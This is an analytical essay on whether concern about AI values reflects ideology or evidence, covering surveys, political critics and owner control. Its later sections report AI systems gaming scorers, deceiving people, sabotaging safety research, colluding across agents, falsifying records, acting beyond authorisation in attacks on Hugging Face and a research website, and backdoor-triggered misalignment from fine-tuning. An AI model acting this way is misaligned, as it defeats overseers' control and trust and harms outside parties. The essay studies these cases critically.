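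If the group would endorse a true claim with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.3, the ratio is 3, and her odds rise to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. A debunking argument that lowers the ratio to 1 brings her back to 20 per cent. It can't take her any lower, because it has only cancelled the testimony. To push her below 20 per cent, the critic would have to show that the group is like the gauge with the badly fitted float, and is more likely to endorse a false claim than a true one.

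Real groups are rarely completely indifferent to the truth. Suppose that a community would endorse the claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.85 if it were false. Its agreement should then raise the reader's estimate only from 20 per cent to about 22. Its rejection should lower her estimate to about 8 per cent, because the community is three times as likely to reject the claim if it is false. So a committed rationalist who decides that one of the premises is false deserves careful attention. By the same reasoning, so does a hostile critic who accepts one, as Torres does in agreeing that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

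A critic still has to show that the ratio is close to 1, and a plausible story about start-ups or science fiction isn't enough. Whether members of the group change their minds would be useful evidence. Carlsmith at least doubled his estimate of the danger within about a year, and Yudkowsky went from trying to build AGI to trying to ban it, so their beliefs evidently weren't fixed from the start. But both became more afraid, which is also what one would expect if their friends were encouraging the fear.

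The origins of the value argument are a better reason to distrust its proponents' probability estimates than its logic. Even a completely successful debunking leaves the logic intact, because anyone can check whether a machine that cares only about a forest has a reason to stop people from switching it off, and the answer doesn't depend on who thought of the example. But when Carlsmith estimates how hard it will be to build a system that doesn't seek power, he relies partly on how likely each possibility seems to him after years of thinking and talking about it. The people he talks to may have influenced that impression.

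### The critic's own origins

Srinivasan doubts that a debunker can establish even this much without assuming what he is trying to prove. She imagines a critic who tells her that she is a feminist only because of her left-wing education. The critic argues that she would have believed something else with a different education, so her method of forming beliefs could easily have led her to false ones.

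She answers that she reflects on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory rather than believing whatever her teachers told her, and that people with patriarchal beliefs use a worse method. The critic replies that her answer assumes feminism is true. It does, but his description of her method also assumes that she doesn't know what she is talking about. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to decide between the two descriptions.

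The same exchange could easily happen over AI. A sociologist tells an alignment researcher that he believes what people in Berkeley believe. The researcher says that he examines arguments and would have rejected this one if it had been bad, and the sociologist replies that everyone in Berkeley thinks that about themselves.

Srinivasan also objects that the debunker's argument may undermine itself. He needs some principle about knowledge, for example that a belief doesn't count as knowledge if its holder's method could easily have produced a false one. But philosophers are much more likely to accept that principle if they trained at Oxford in recent years. If accidents of upbringing undermine beliefs, they undermine his principle too. Likewise, the sociologist would probably think differently about AI if she had studied computer science.

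Srinivasan argues that the debunker can make people notice that whenever they think they know something people from other backgrounds deny, they have to assume they were lucky in their background. This assumption is often harmless. William Paley, who died four years before Charles Darwin was born, believed that a designer had made living things. People today are luckier than Paley, and it isn't arrogant to say so, because he would probably have changed his mind if he had seen Darwin's evidence. The assumption is more uncomfortable in ethics. Srinivasan doesn't expect to talk a sincere Catholic theologian out of his views on homosexuality, and any reason she can give for thinking she is the lucky one already assumes that she is right.

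The value argument seems closer to Paley's case, since most of its premises are predictions that evidence could support or undermine. But Paley's followers could wait for Darwin's theory without harm, while if Yudkowsky is right, the decisive evidence about AI may arrive too late to use.

Srinivasan also notes that some critics make only claims of function, and don't care whether a belief is true. The historian Samuel Moyn, for example, argues that talk of human rights has helped to justify Western intervention and made it easier to ignore inequality, but he doesn't claim that torture is acceptable. Such critics can try to change how people describe the world as well as what they believe about it. Srinivasan's example is replacing "prostitute" with "sex worker", which makes it natural to ask whether someone's labour rights are protected. Similarly, talking about the "alignment problem" leads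 people to ask what a machine values, while talking about "AI monopolies" leads them to ask who owns it. A critic can reasonably want people to ask about ownership more often, but the question of what the machine values would still need an answer.

### Who holds the value argument

Critics who attribute the argument to its holders' politics need to know what those politics are. *EA Survey 2022*, which covers 3,567 effective altruists, puts 76.6 per cent of them on the left and 2.9 per cent on the right. Two years later, about 70 per cent were on the left, 4.5 per cent were on the right and 7.3 per cent called themselves libertarian. Far fewer people answered the later survey, so the change may not mean much.

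Rationalists have been more libertarian. Of the roughly 1,500 people who answered LessWrong's 2014 reader survey, about a quarter chose "libertarian" as their politics, and about two thirds chose "liberal" or "social democratic".

*EA Survey* reports how about 3,000 effective altruists rated different causes, and AI risk ranked near the top with global poverty and biosecurity. The respondents chose to take part, and not all of them accept the argument that a powerful AI's values matter. People who joined the community because of malaria nets and people who joined because of Bostrom are counted equally in the figures on respondents' politics.

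The figures count against the claim that the argument appeals mainly to libertarians. They count less against a critic like Morozov, who could say that many people vote for the left and still think like economists. That may be true, but if people's politics can differ so much from the ideology in their beliefs, such a critic can no longer use the politics of Silicon Valley as evidence of that ideology.

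AI researchers are a better test in one way, because most of them have no connection with effective altruism. In late 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

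Only about 15 per cent of the researchers surveyed responded, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Researchers' interests could also bias them either way. Someone who works on AI might enjoy thinking that her field will decide the fate of humanity, but she might also lose her job if governments believed her. Knowing how to train a model also doesn't make someone good at predicting the end of the world. Still, the result shows that the worry isn't confined to one small subculture.

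The American public is not very divided over AI risk either. When Rethink Priorities asked US adults to rate various causes, Democrats rated most of them higher than Republicans did. The gap was large for climate change, moderate for global health and farmed animals, and small for AI risk. Only about 1 per cent of the public had heard of effective altruism, so hardly anyone can have rated AI risk highly out of loyalty to the movement. Respondents could still have picked up its arguments from the news without knowing where they came from.

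### Agreement between people who read the same books

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter of March 2023, published a Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck; and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

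Nobody can explain a list like that by the politics of one party. But the list is much weaker evidence that the value argument is correct, partly because the signatories agreed on a policy and not on the reasons for it. The statement's preamble mentions economic obsolescence, lost civil liberties and threats to national security as well as extinction. Someone who thought superintelligence would obey its owners perfectly could sign because she feared the owners.

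The signatories' opinions also aren't independent. Suppose five people endorse a claim, and each endorsement on its own has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the five reached their conclusions separately, the ratios multiply to 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, and a reader who initially gave the claim a 20 per cent chance of being true should now give it more than 98 per cent. If four of them are only repeating the fifth, the combined ratio is still 3, and she should give it about 43 per cent. A list of thousands of signatures looks like the first case but could be close to the second.

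Most cases are somewhere in between. Bengio understands neural networks very well and could have rejected what he read, so his agreement adds something to Bostrom's. A broadcaster who takes Bengio's word for it adds very little. Agreement among alignment researchers has the same problem, since many of them read *Superintelligence* and LessWrong first and joined the field because they were convinced. If a survey found that they all accepted the argument, the result would mostly reflect how people enter the field.

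Samuel Butler and Norbert Wiener wrote too early to have read any of this, so their worries are more independent, although both knew far less about AI than Bengio does. Even some of the early writers knew each other, since I. J. Good had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War.

Critics influence one another too. Gebru and Torres wrote their paper together, later writers draw on it, and many of those writers have also read Chiang. If ten of them call the value argument a product of Silicon Valley, their agreement is weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

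### The view from the right

Several well-known people on the American right also read the worry about AI as ideology, but as the ideology of their opponents. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) compare Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) with two other texts. They report that Andreessen treats both talk of existential risk and the study of technology ethics as harmful to progress. He often portrays critics of technology as "Luddites" or "communists" and associates their caution with authoritarian government.

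Andreessen counts both Yudkowsky and Gebru as enemies of growth, while Gebru and Torres say Yudkowsky shares Andreessen's belief in a machine paradise.

In a stranger reading, described in Jon Lindsay's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), Peter Thiel warns of an "antichrist" who would use fear of AI and climate change to set up a global tyranny. Lindsay says Thiel looks to AI-enabled surveillance states and military competition to hold this tyranny back. Thiel has named two candidates for the antichrist, Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute he once helped to fund.

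In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. He also accused it of trying to bring in "woke AI" through the laws of Democratic states.

Thiel's fear of tyranny has some basis, since any authority strong enough to enforce Yudkowsky's worldwide ban could abuse its power. But this is an objection to the ban, and a threat can be real even if the response to it would be dangerous. Thiel makes the same diagnosis of people who worry about climate change, which is real. If he would find a budding tyranny behind true and false warnings alike, his diagnosis is no evidence for or against the threat from AI.

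Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, thinks talk of AGI sounds like religious prophecy, with raptured nerds and a robot apocalypse. He applies this to optimists like Demis Hassabis as well as to Yudkowsky. He also complains that the prophecies contradict each other, since AI is supposed to bring both order and chaos, and in logic anything follows from a contradiction. That is a fair criticism of an author who predicts both at once, but it isn't a contradiction to say that AI could bring order if people manage it well and chaos if they don't.

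Other readings, including Stross's, also appeal to religion. This explanation is hard to test against survey data. About 80 per cent of the effective altruists in *EA Survey 2022* were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, which might count against it, but a critic can reply that people who have lost their religion are the most likely to need a new one. If the explanation fits believers and unbelievers equally well, neither a religious nor a non-religious majority would support it.

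Lindsay's better argument is about machines rather than religion. He puts the chance of AGI arriving by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero, because he thinks computers can't care about anything or make real commitments to people. This directly challenges the premise that AI will become powerful. But a machine might not need to care about anything to be dangerous, just as the robot vacuum cleaner didn't care about driving backwards.

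### What opposite diagnoses show

Critics have variously called the worry about AI capitalist, neoliberal, eugenic, communist, woke and religious. They can't all be right about its content, since no argument has premises that are both communist and neoliberal. Most of them found in it whatever they already disliked, so a reader who trusted them all equally would learn much more about the critics than about the argument.

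Attacks from both political sides don't show that the argument has no political content. Both sides may be wrong about its politics, but one may be right. Nor do such attacks suggest that the argument is true, since both Christians and atheists criticize astrology.

Some of the claims about the belief's origin and function can also be partly true at once, because different people may hold the same belief for different reasons. An investor might worry about AI because he knows how ruthless companies are, and an official might welcome the worry because it would give her more power.

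Critics on the left and right, whether they call alignment technocratic or authoritarian, all complain that fear of superintelligence would lead to a small group of experts and officials making important decisions. Thiel and Gebru have little else in common and are unlikely to have got the idea from each other, so their agreement deserves more weight than another endorsement from Berkeley. The agreement is evidence about what might happen if governments acted on the argument, not about what a superintelligence would do.

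### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare Andreessen's manifesto with one text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, and one from Gebru's institute, DAIR. They examine the views in each text on the future, the social order, science and people's power to change course.

| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
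|---|---|---|---|
| What to fear most | Human extinction | Stagnation and regulation | Deeper inequality |
| Who should steer technology | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs and markets | The communities it affects |
| What to do | Build a worldwide "off switch" for AI development | Build faster | Share out power, and refuse to build harmful systems |

The three texts differ in their politics. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe MIRI's solution as implicitly technocratic, Andreessen's as libertarian and DAIR's as left-wing. But one text can't represent a whole movement, and a research philosophy isn't really the same kind of document as a manifesto.

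The comparison also doesn't show whether the politics or the forecast came first. Someone who already trusted experts and world government might be more willing to believe in a danger that only they could deal with. But anyone who became convinced that a single careless laboratory could kill everyone would have good reason to want governments to act together, whatever their earlier politics. Yudkowsky went from being among the extropians to supporting a worldwide ban, which suggests that the forecast changed his politics.

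Oldenburg and Papyshev mainly criticize all three texts as deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people do what it recommends. This seems too harsh. A doctor who tells a patient that he will die unless he stops smoking is not a fatalist, and she may be right. Whether MIRI's warning is dogmatic depends on how good its evidence is, which a comparison of narratives can't establish.

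### Where the two sides part

In *Why They Disagree*, three business-school researchers used language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled every premise as a fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. They also filled in premises that the guest had left unstated.

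On existential risk, the researchers had 106 pessimistic conclusions and 87 optimistic ones. They paired each pessimistic conclusion with each optimistic one from a different speaker, and found that the two contradicted each other in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the root of each disagreement, meaning a point that would still divide the speakers even if they settled everything else. On average, the roots were:

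- causal claims, 40.1 per cent;
- forecasts, 25.7 per cent;
- present facts, 19.0 per cent;
- values, 11.1 per cent.

Definitions made up the small remainder. Value judgements accounted for 16.6 per cent of the premises in these arguments, so the speakers disagreed about values less often than they brought them up. AI companions were an exception. About a third of the guests' disagreements on that subject were over values, because they differed on whether friendship with a machine counts as friendship.

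Guests on one podcast are not a random sample of people who argue about AI, and language models did most of the classifying. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but their check covered only the first stage. An earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months of discussion, also traced their disagreement mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes.

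A critic of the value argument can reasonably reply that the researchers studied the reasons people gave and explicitly make no claim about why people gave them. Ideology could make some causal claims seem obvious and others far-fetched, and would then show up in the data as a disagreement about causes. For example, someone who trusts markets may find it easy to believe that good AI systems will keep bad ones in check.

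But then the causal claim needs examining. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, told Fridman that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so nobody will keep a decisive lead, and that every new technology has produced countermeasures. Roman Yampolskiy told Fridman that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance to develop any. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether countermeasures would arrive in time, and even a complete account of their politics wouldn't show who is right.

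## Whether an AI's values can differ from its owner's wishes

Ownership-first critics and defenders of the value argument also disagree about whether owning an AI system is enough to make it do what the owner wants. If it nearly always is, asking what a machine values is a roundabout way of asking what its owner values. If it often isn't, a generous owner will have much the same trouble as a greedy one. People could only guess at the answer when Chiang wrote about strawberry fields in 2017, but by late 2026 they had plenty of evidence, which didn't all favour one side.

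### How far owners can steer a chatbot

Chatbots' political leanings seem to vary with who made them. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked popular language models to describe politically important people in the six official UN languages, then analysed the moral judgements in the descriptions. Models from different parts of the world judged people differently. American models differed from one another over progressive values, much as the public had suspected. The researchers conclude that a model's stance "appears to reflect the worldview of its creator".

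It is right to be cautious about attributing a model's values to its owner, because a company and the text it trains on often come from the same place. Researchers found that a single model gave different judgements in different languages. The owner was the same each time, so the difference may well come from what people have written in those languages.

Kronlund-Drouault (2024), in *Propaganda is All You Need*, uses Marx's point about ruling ideas to explain the leanings, and argues that for-profit companies steer their models towards capitalist views. His own evidence is thin. He trained GPT-2, a small and old model, on Trotskyist texts and measured how far apart it placed certain pairs of words, which he admits he cherry-picked. After training, communism and authoritarianism were more than three times as far apart as before, and fascism and capitalism were much closer together. Unrelated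 words also moved in ways he couldn't explain. The experiment shows that whoever trains a model can shift its associations, but it is little evidence of why companies train theirs as they do.

The best-known attempt to give a chatbot its owner's politics is Grok, from Musk's company xAI. Musk wanted an alternative to models he considered too "woke", but in late 2023 early users found that Grok's answers were often progressive as well. Musk blamed the internet text in its training data.

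In 2025 xAI repeatedly changed Grok's system prompt, the instructions a company gives its chatbot before every conversation. In May Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, and xAI said someone had changed the prompt without permission. In early July the company told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised, blaming a faulty update that had been live for 16 hours.

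That same month, Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok named low birth rates instead, a concern he often raises. The New York Times put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July the answers to more than half had moved to the right, while the answers to about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left.

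An owner can change a chatbot's opinion overnight by typing a sentence, and no voter or regulator had any say in what Musk typed. This is good evidence for the ownership-first critique. But Musk had much more control over Grok's instructions than over what Grok did with them. Nobody at xAI seems to have wanted the Hitler posts, and the company can't have planned Grok's move to the left on social issues either.

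### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also make its model refuse a powerful customer. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use it for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States, and the two sides couldn't agree.

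In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon remove a supplier's products and stop contractors from using them in Pentagon work. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

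Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Steptoe explains in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) that the law in the San Francisco case requires the government to show that the supplier has a bad motive, while the appeals court held that the law in the Washington case does not. The judges had no reason to doubt that the company's intentions were noble, but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

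Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and a week later 17 former national security officials filed a brief supporting it. They warned that no company can keep a promise of safety if the Pentagon blacklists companies for any safeguard it dislikes. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government urged the full court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

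The Pentagon had a contract and the president's support, but it couldn't get the terms it wanted for Claude and could only stop using the model. Control stayed with the company that trained it, as critics who put ownership first would predict. But the two sides were fighting over restrictions in the model itself, which neither would have done if a model's values made no difference.

The government also showed the court that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Anthropic may have wanted that refusal, or Claude may have applied a rule more broadly than Anthropic intended. Either could endanger an operation, so the court didn't need to know which had happened. The distinction matters for judging whether owners control their AIs, but outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

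### Training that changes more than anyone asked for

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The examples weren't about politics, morality or the future of AI.

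The researchers then asked the model open questions on other subjects. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight questions they selected were malicious or alarming. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and advised a bored user to take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

The control experiments are more informative than the 20 per cent figure. Training on safe code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a security class. The insecure code alone therefore can't have caused the change. The model seems to have learned something closer to a character, an assistant that harms the people who trust it.

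In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. The trained model then gave bad answers almost only when the phrase was present. An owner who didn't know the phrase could have tested the model for weeks and found nothing wrong.

Other researchers have found the same effect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises studies in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports produced it in three other families of models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training a Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty lowered the rate to between 20 and 25 per cent.

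Kronlund-Drouault suggests that these experiments measure how well a model fits the ruling culture. That may be true of a few answers, but people could object to the advice about sleeping pills without sharing the ruling class's values.

Owners have some ways to respond. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore a model that had gone wrong in this way. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that the damage is broad but uneven, and that activity inside the original model partly predicts which answers will go bad. If that holds up, a company might be able to anticipate some of the bad answers.

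Similar behaviour can arise without training on sabotaged code, which a sensible company would avoid. Companies train models on tasks with automatic scoring, and models learn to cheat the scorer. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks from the company's real training. The model also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the same act had different effects depending on whether somebody had permitted it.

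### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious known case outside a laboratory experiment began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It launched tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that use tools and work through many steps without supervision. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened.

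METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

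In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, explains that the agents already had a way to work out the answers, which she had assumed they were trying to steal. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to check how they had got the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the answers would have passed without an attack.

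The agents also recorded that what they were doing was outside their task and unethical. They joined in because they expected the cheating research to be useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained entries that agents had falsified, though the falsified entries it found were small tests. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to deceive the scorer.

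METR's evidence has limits. The investigators couldn't run the main model, they had to rely on other AI systems to read most of the records, and their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI could remove confidential material before publication, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

*UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the British government's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took unauthorised actions in tests, including an attempt to trick a person into running malicious code. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes incidents involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but took months to discover and disclose them.

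In November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written software to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran it. The company suspects, but is not certain, that this behaviour came from a safety measure, which was training the model to resist hidden instructions from outsiders.

### Values, bad tasks or haste

OpenAI calls the July attack an unintended "byproduct" of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. One of Cotra's readers similarly says the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task. On this reading, the incident shows only that OpenAI designed the evaluation badly.

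An experiment with Google's Gemini agents partly supports this. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, citing an American news report, says that in October a company called Trajectory Labs deliberately gave agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. About 40 of them began probing the real website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, though nobody had told them to break into anything. Epoch AI couldn't confirm which models were involved, so their identification as Gemini depends on Trajectory Labs.

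A bad task clearly helps cause this behaviour, but it can't fully explain it. Suppose a homeowner tells a builder to finish the kitchen by Friday whatever happens, and the builder takes tiles from the house next door. The order was foolish, but most builders would still have phoned to say the tiles were late. They differ from the thief in what they are willing to do to finish a job. One of OpenAI's agents behaved more like the honest builders. In a passage quoted on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, it judges the attack malicious and takes no part.

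The task also does not easily explain why the agents helped one another. Nobody instructed them to sacrifice a run for the benefit of other agents. Helping may have been a habit from earlier training, but a habit that carries over into new situations is close to what "value" means in the value argument.

Another explanation from ownership-first critics is that OpenAI was in a hurry. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November. Inc. Russia reports that the complaint mentions at least 80 incidents and alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger but didn't properly isolate its experimental systems. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a group of state attorneys general had already blamed the company for failing to test responsibly. OpenAI rejects California's accusation.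 Its spokesman, quoted in Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*, says that the company has added safeguards and that the whole industry faces similar risks.

These are allegations, but they are plausible. A more careful company might have kept its agents off the internet, as another of Cotra's readers suggested. But haste would explain only how the agents got onto the internet, not what they did there. A more patient company would have seen the same behaviour in an isolated test environment and learned that its agents did not follow instructions.

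OpenAI's point about the rest of the industry could support either side, because if every developer has the same trouble, the cause may be the technology or the competition they all face. Comparing them with an owner under no commercial pressure would help show which it is, but no such owner has trained a comparable model and reported the results.

Cotra is more alarmed than most. She thinks the attack was more than half of the way from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and that agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company within another six months. That is one investigator's judgement, and much of it is a forecast about how fast agents will improve. But the attack has already happened, and in it seven hundred agents did something their owner had not asked for and did not want.

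### When obedience is the danger

Disobedience isn't the only thing to fear from a powerful machine. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, start from the opposite worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them may refuse or warn others. If AI can do their jobs, a few people could manage without them. The report describes three dangers:

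- **Open loyalty.** A leader replaces staff with AI systems that obey only the leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody builds a system that appears to serve a government or company but really serves one person.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has far better AI than anyone else, and uses it to plan strategy, develop weapons or break into computers.

In each case the machine does exactly what somebody wants. This argument puts ownership first, though the people making it also take superintelligence seriously. But the report's remedies include changing what the machine values. It recommends that AI systems refuse to help with a coup no matter who gives the order, and that outsiders inspect systems for secret loyalties. These inspections would be difficult because a model can behave well until it receives the right words, as Betley's trigger phrase shows. The report also recommends sharing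 access to the best systems so that no single group has a monopoly.

Someone would have to decide what an AI refuses to do, and the Anthropic case shows how quickly people start to argue about who that should be. The company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons resemble the ones Forethought recommends. But the Pentagon had asked only for lawful uses, and the court thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from performing tasks the contract allowed. When a model refuses, the decision belongs to a private company that nobody elected, whereas an officer who refuses an order can defend the refusal before a court martial. A legislature could write the list of refusals instead, and a political institution would then be deciding what a machine values.

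### Institutions that stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control without a coup or a rebellious machine. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't work without people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to produce it and pass it on.

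AI could replace human decision-makers a little at a time. Suppose a bank lets a system approve small loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, and rival banks do the same. The system then takes over larger loans, and later the bank's investments, because a committee of humans is too slow. Each step is sensible, and each system does as it is told. After 20 years, the directors still have the legal power to overrule the systems, but they no longer understand the decisions well enough to do it, and a bank that tried would lose money.

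A government that gets its revenue from AI companies starts to resemble Butterick's petrostates. The companies can spend their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think humanity could permanently lose power this way, even if nobody planned it.

One could object that people with obedient machines would ask them for help. A voter could ask her AI how she was losing influence and what to do about it. This objection is good for the early years, when most people still have jobs and governments still need their taxes, but weaker later, because advice is of little use to someone with nothing left to bargain with. A company that told its AI to slow down would also lose business to companies that didn't. So the argument depends on whether people act while institutions still need them, and it doesn't include a deadline for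 acting.

If Kulveit and colleagues are right, changing the owner of one company would achieve little, because the new owner would face the same competitors. Making each machine obey its owner wouldn't be enough either. Governments would need to make rules that bind every owner at once, or the machines would need to care about the people their owners no longer need.

### A model with invented numbers

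Call p the chance that a powerful AI system does what its owner wants. Then score how well things turn out for the public on a scale where 100 is excellent. All the numbers here are invented:

- The system obeys a private company: 40.
- It obeys an accountable public owner: 70.
- It disobeys, with whatever goals its training happened to leave: 0.
- It disobeys, but researchers have managed to give it decent values: 60.

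If the system obeys its owner with probability p, the expected benefit is 30 × p points from changing the owner and 60 × (1 − p) points from improving the system's values. This is because changing the owner helps only if the system obeys, while improving its values helps only if it doesn't.

| Chance of obedience (p) | Benefit of changing the owner | Benefit of improving the machine's values |
|---|---|---|
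| 0.95 | 28.5 | 3 |
| 0.80 | 24 | 12 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 20 | 20 |
| 0.50 | 15 | 30 |

With these scores, a better owner and better values are equally valuable when p, the chance that the owner gets their way, is two thirds. Someone who thinks owners nearly always get their way should therefore put ownership first, while someone who gives them an even chance should put values first. In general, if a better owner is worth B and better values are worth V, they are equally valuable when p = V ÷ (B + V).

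The result depends on the scores as much as on p. Suppose disobedience with bad goals is scored −240 instead of 0 because it would kill everyone. Better values are then worth 300 points if the AI disobeys, and improving them matters more than changing the owner unless p is above about 0.91. Two people who agree that p is 0.85 can therefore disagree about what to do. With the original scores, changing the owner is worth 25.5 points and improving values is worth 9. With the catastrophic score, improving values is worth 45.

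In the model, an AI's obedience doesn't depend on who owns it, but a careful owner may raise p. Suppose a private company rushes its testing and gets a p of 0.8, while a public owner takes its time and gets 0.9. With the original scores, the expected score rises from 32 (0.8 × 40) under the private company to 63 (0.9 × 70) under the public owner. Of that 31-point gain, 7 points come from the extra care. OpenAI's impossible tasks suggest that this effect is real, though nobody knows how large it is.

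Alignment research can also aim at obedience instead of good values, and then its worth depends on who gives the orders. Raising p from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 4 points under the private company and 7 under the public owner. If the owner is a would-be dictator whose obedient machine would bring a score of −50, the same increase takes away 5 points. Forethought worries about this case, which explains why some people who want safe machines don't want perfectly obedient ones.

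### What would change the estimate

Nobody can determine p from the 2026 incidents, partly because the answer depends on what one counts. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and about 1,200 of them, or at most about 6 per cent, joined the unauthorised exchange of messages, which suggests a fairly high p. But METR found that of the 533 agents that had been taking part for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined it. These agents weren't a random sample, since most had already started to cheat. Even so, an agent may have a good record only because it never had an opportunity to misbehave.

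Besides, p surely varies with the job. It is high when Musk wants a chatbot to express concern about birth rates, and lower when a thousand agents work for days without supervision. The value argument is about systems more capable than either, so evidence from the agents is more relevant to it, though they are still far from superintelligent.

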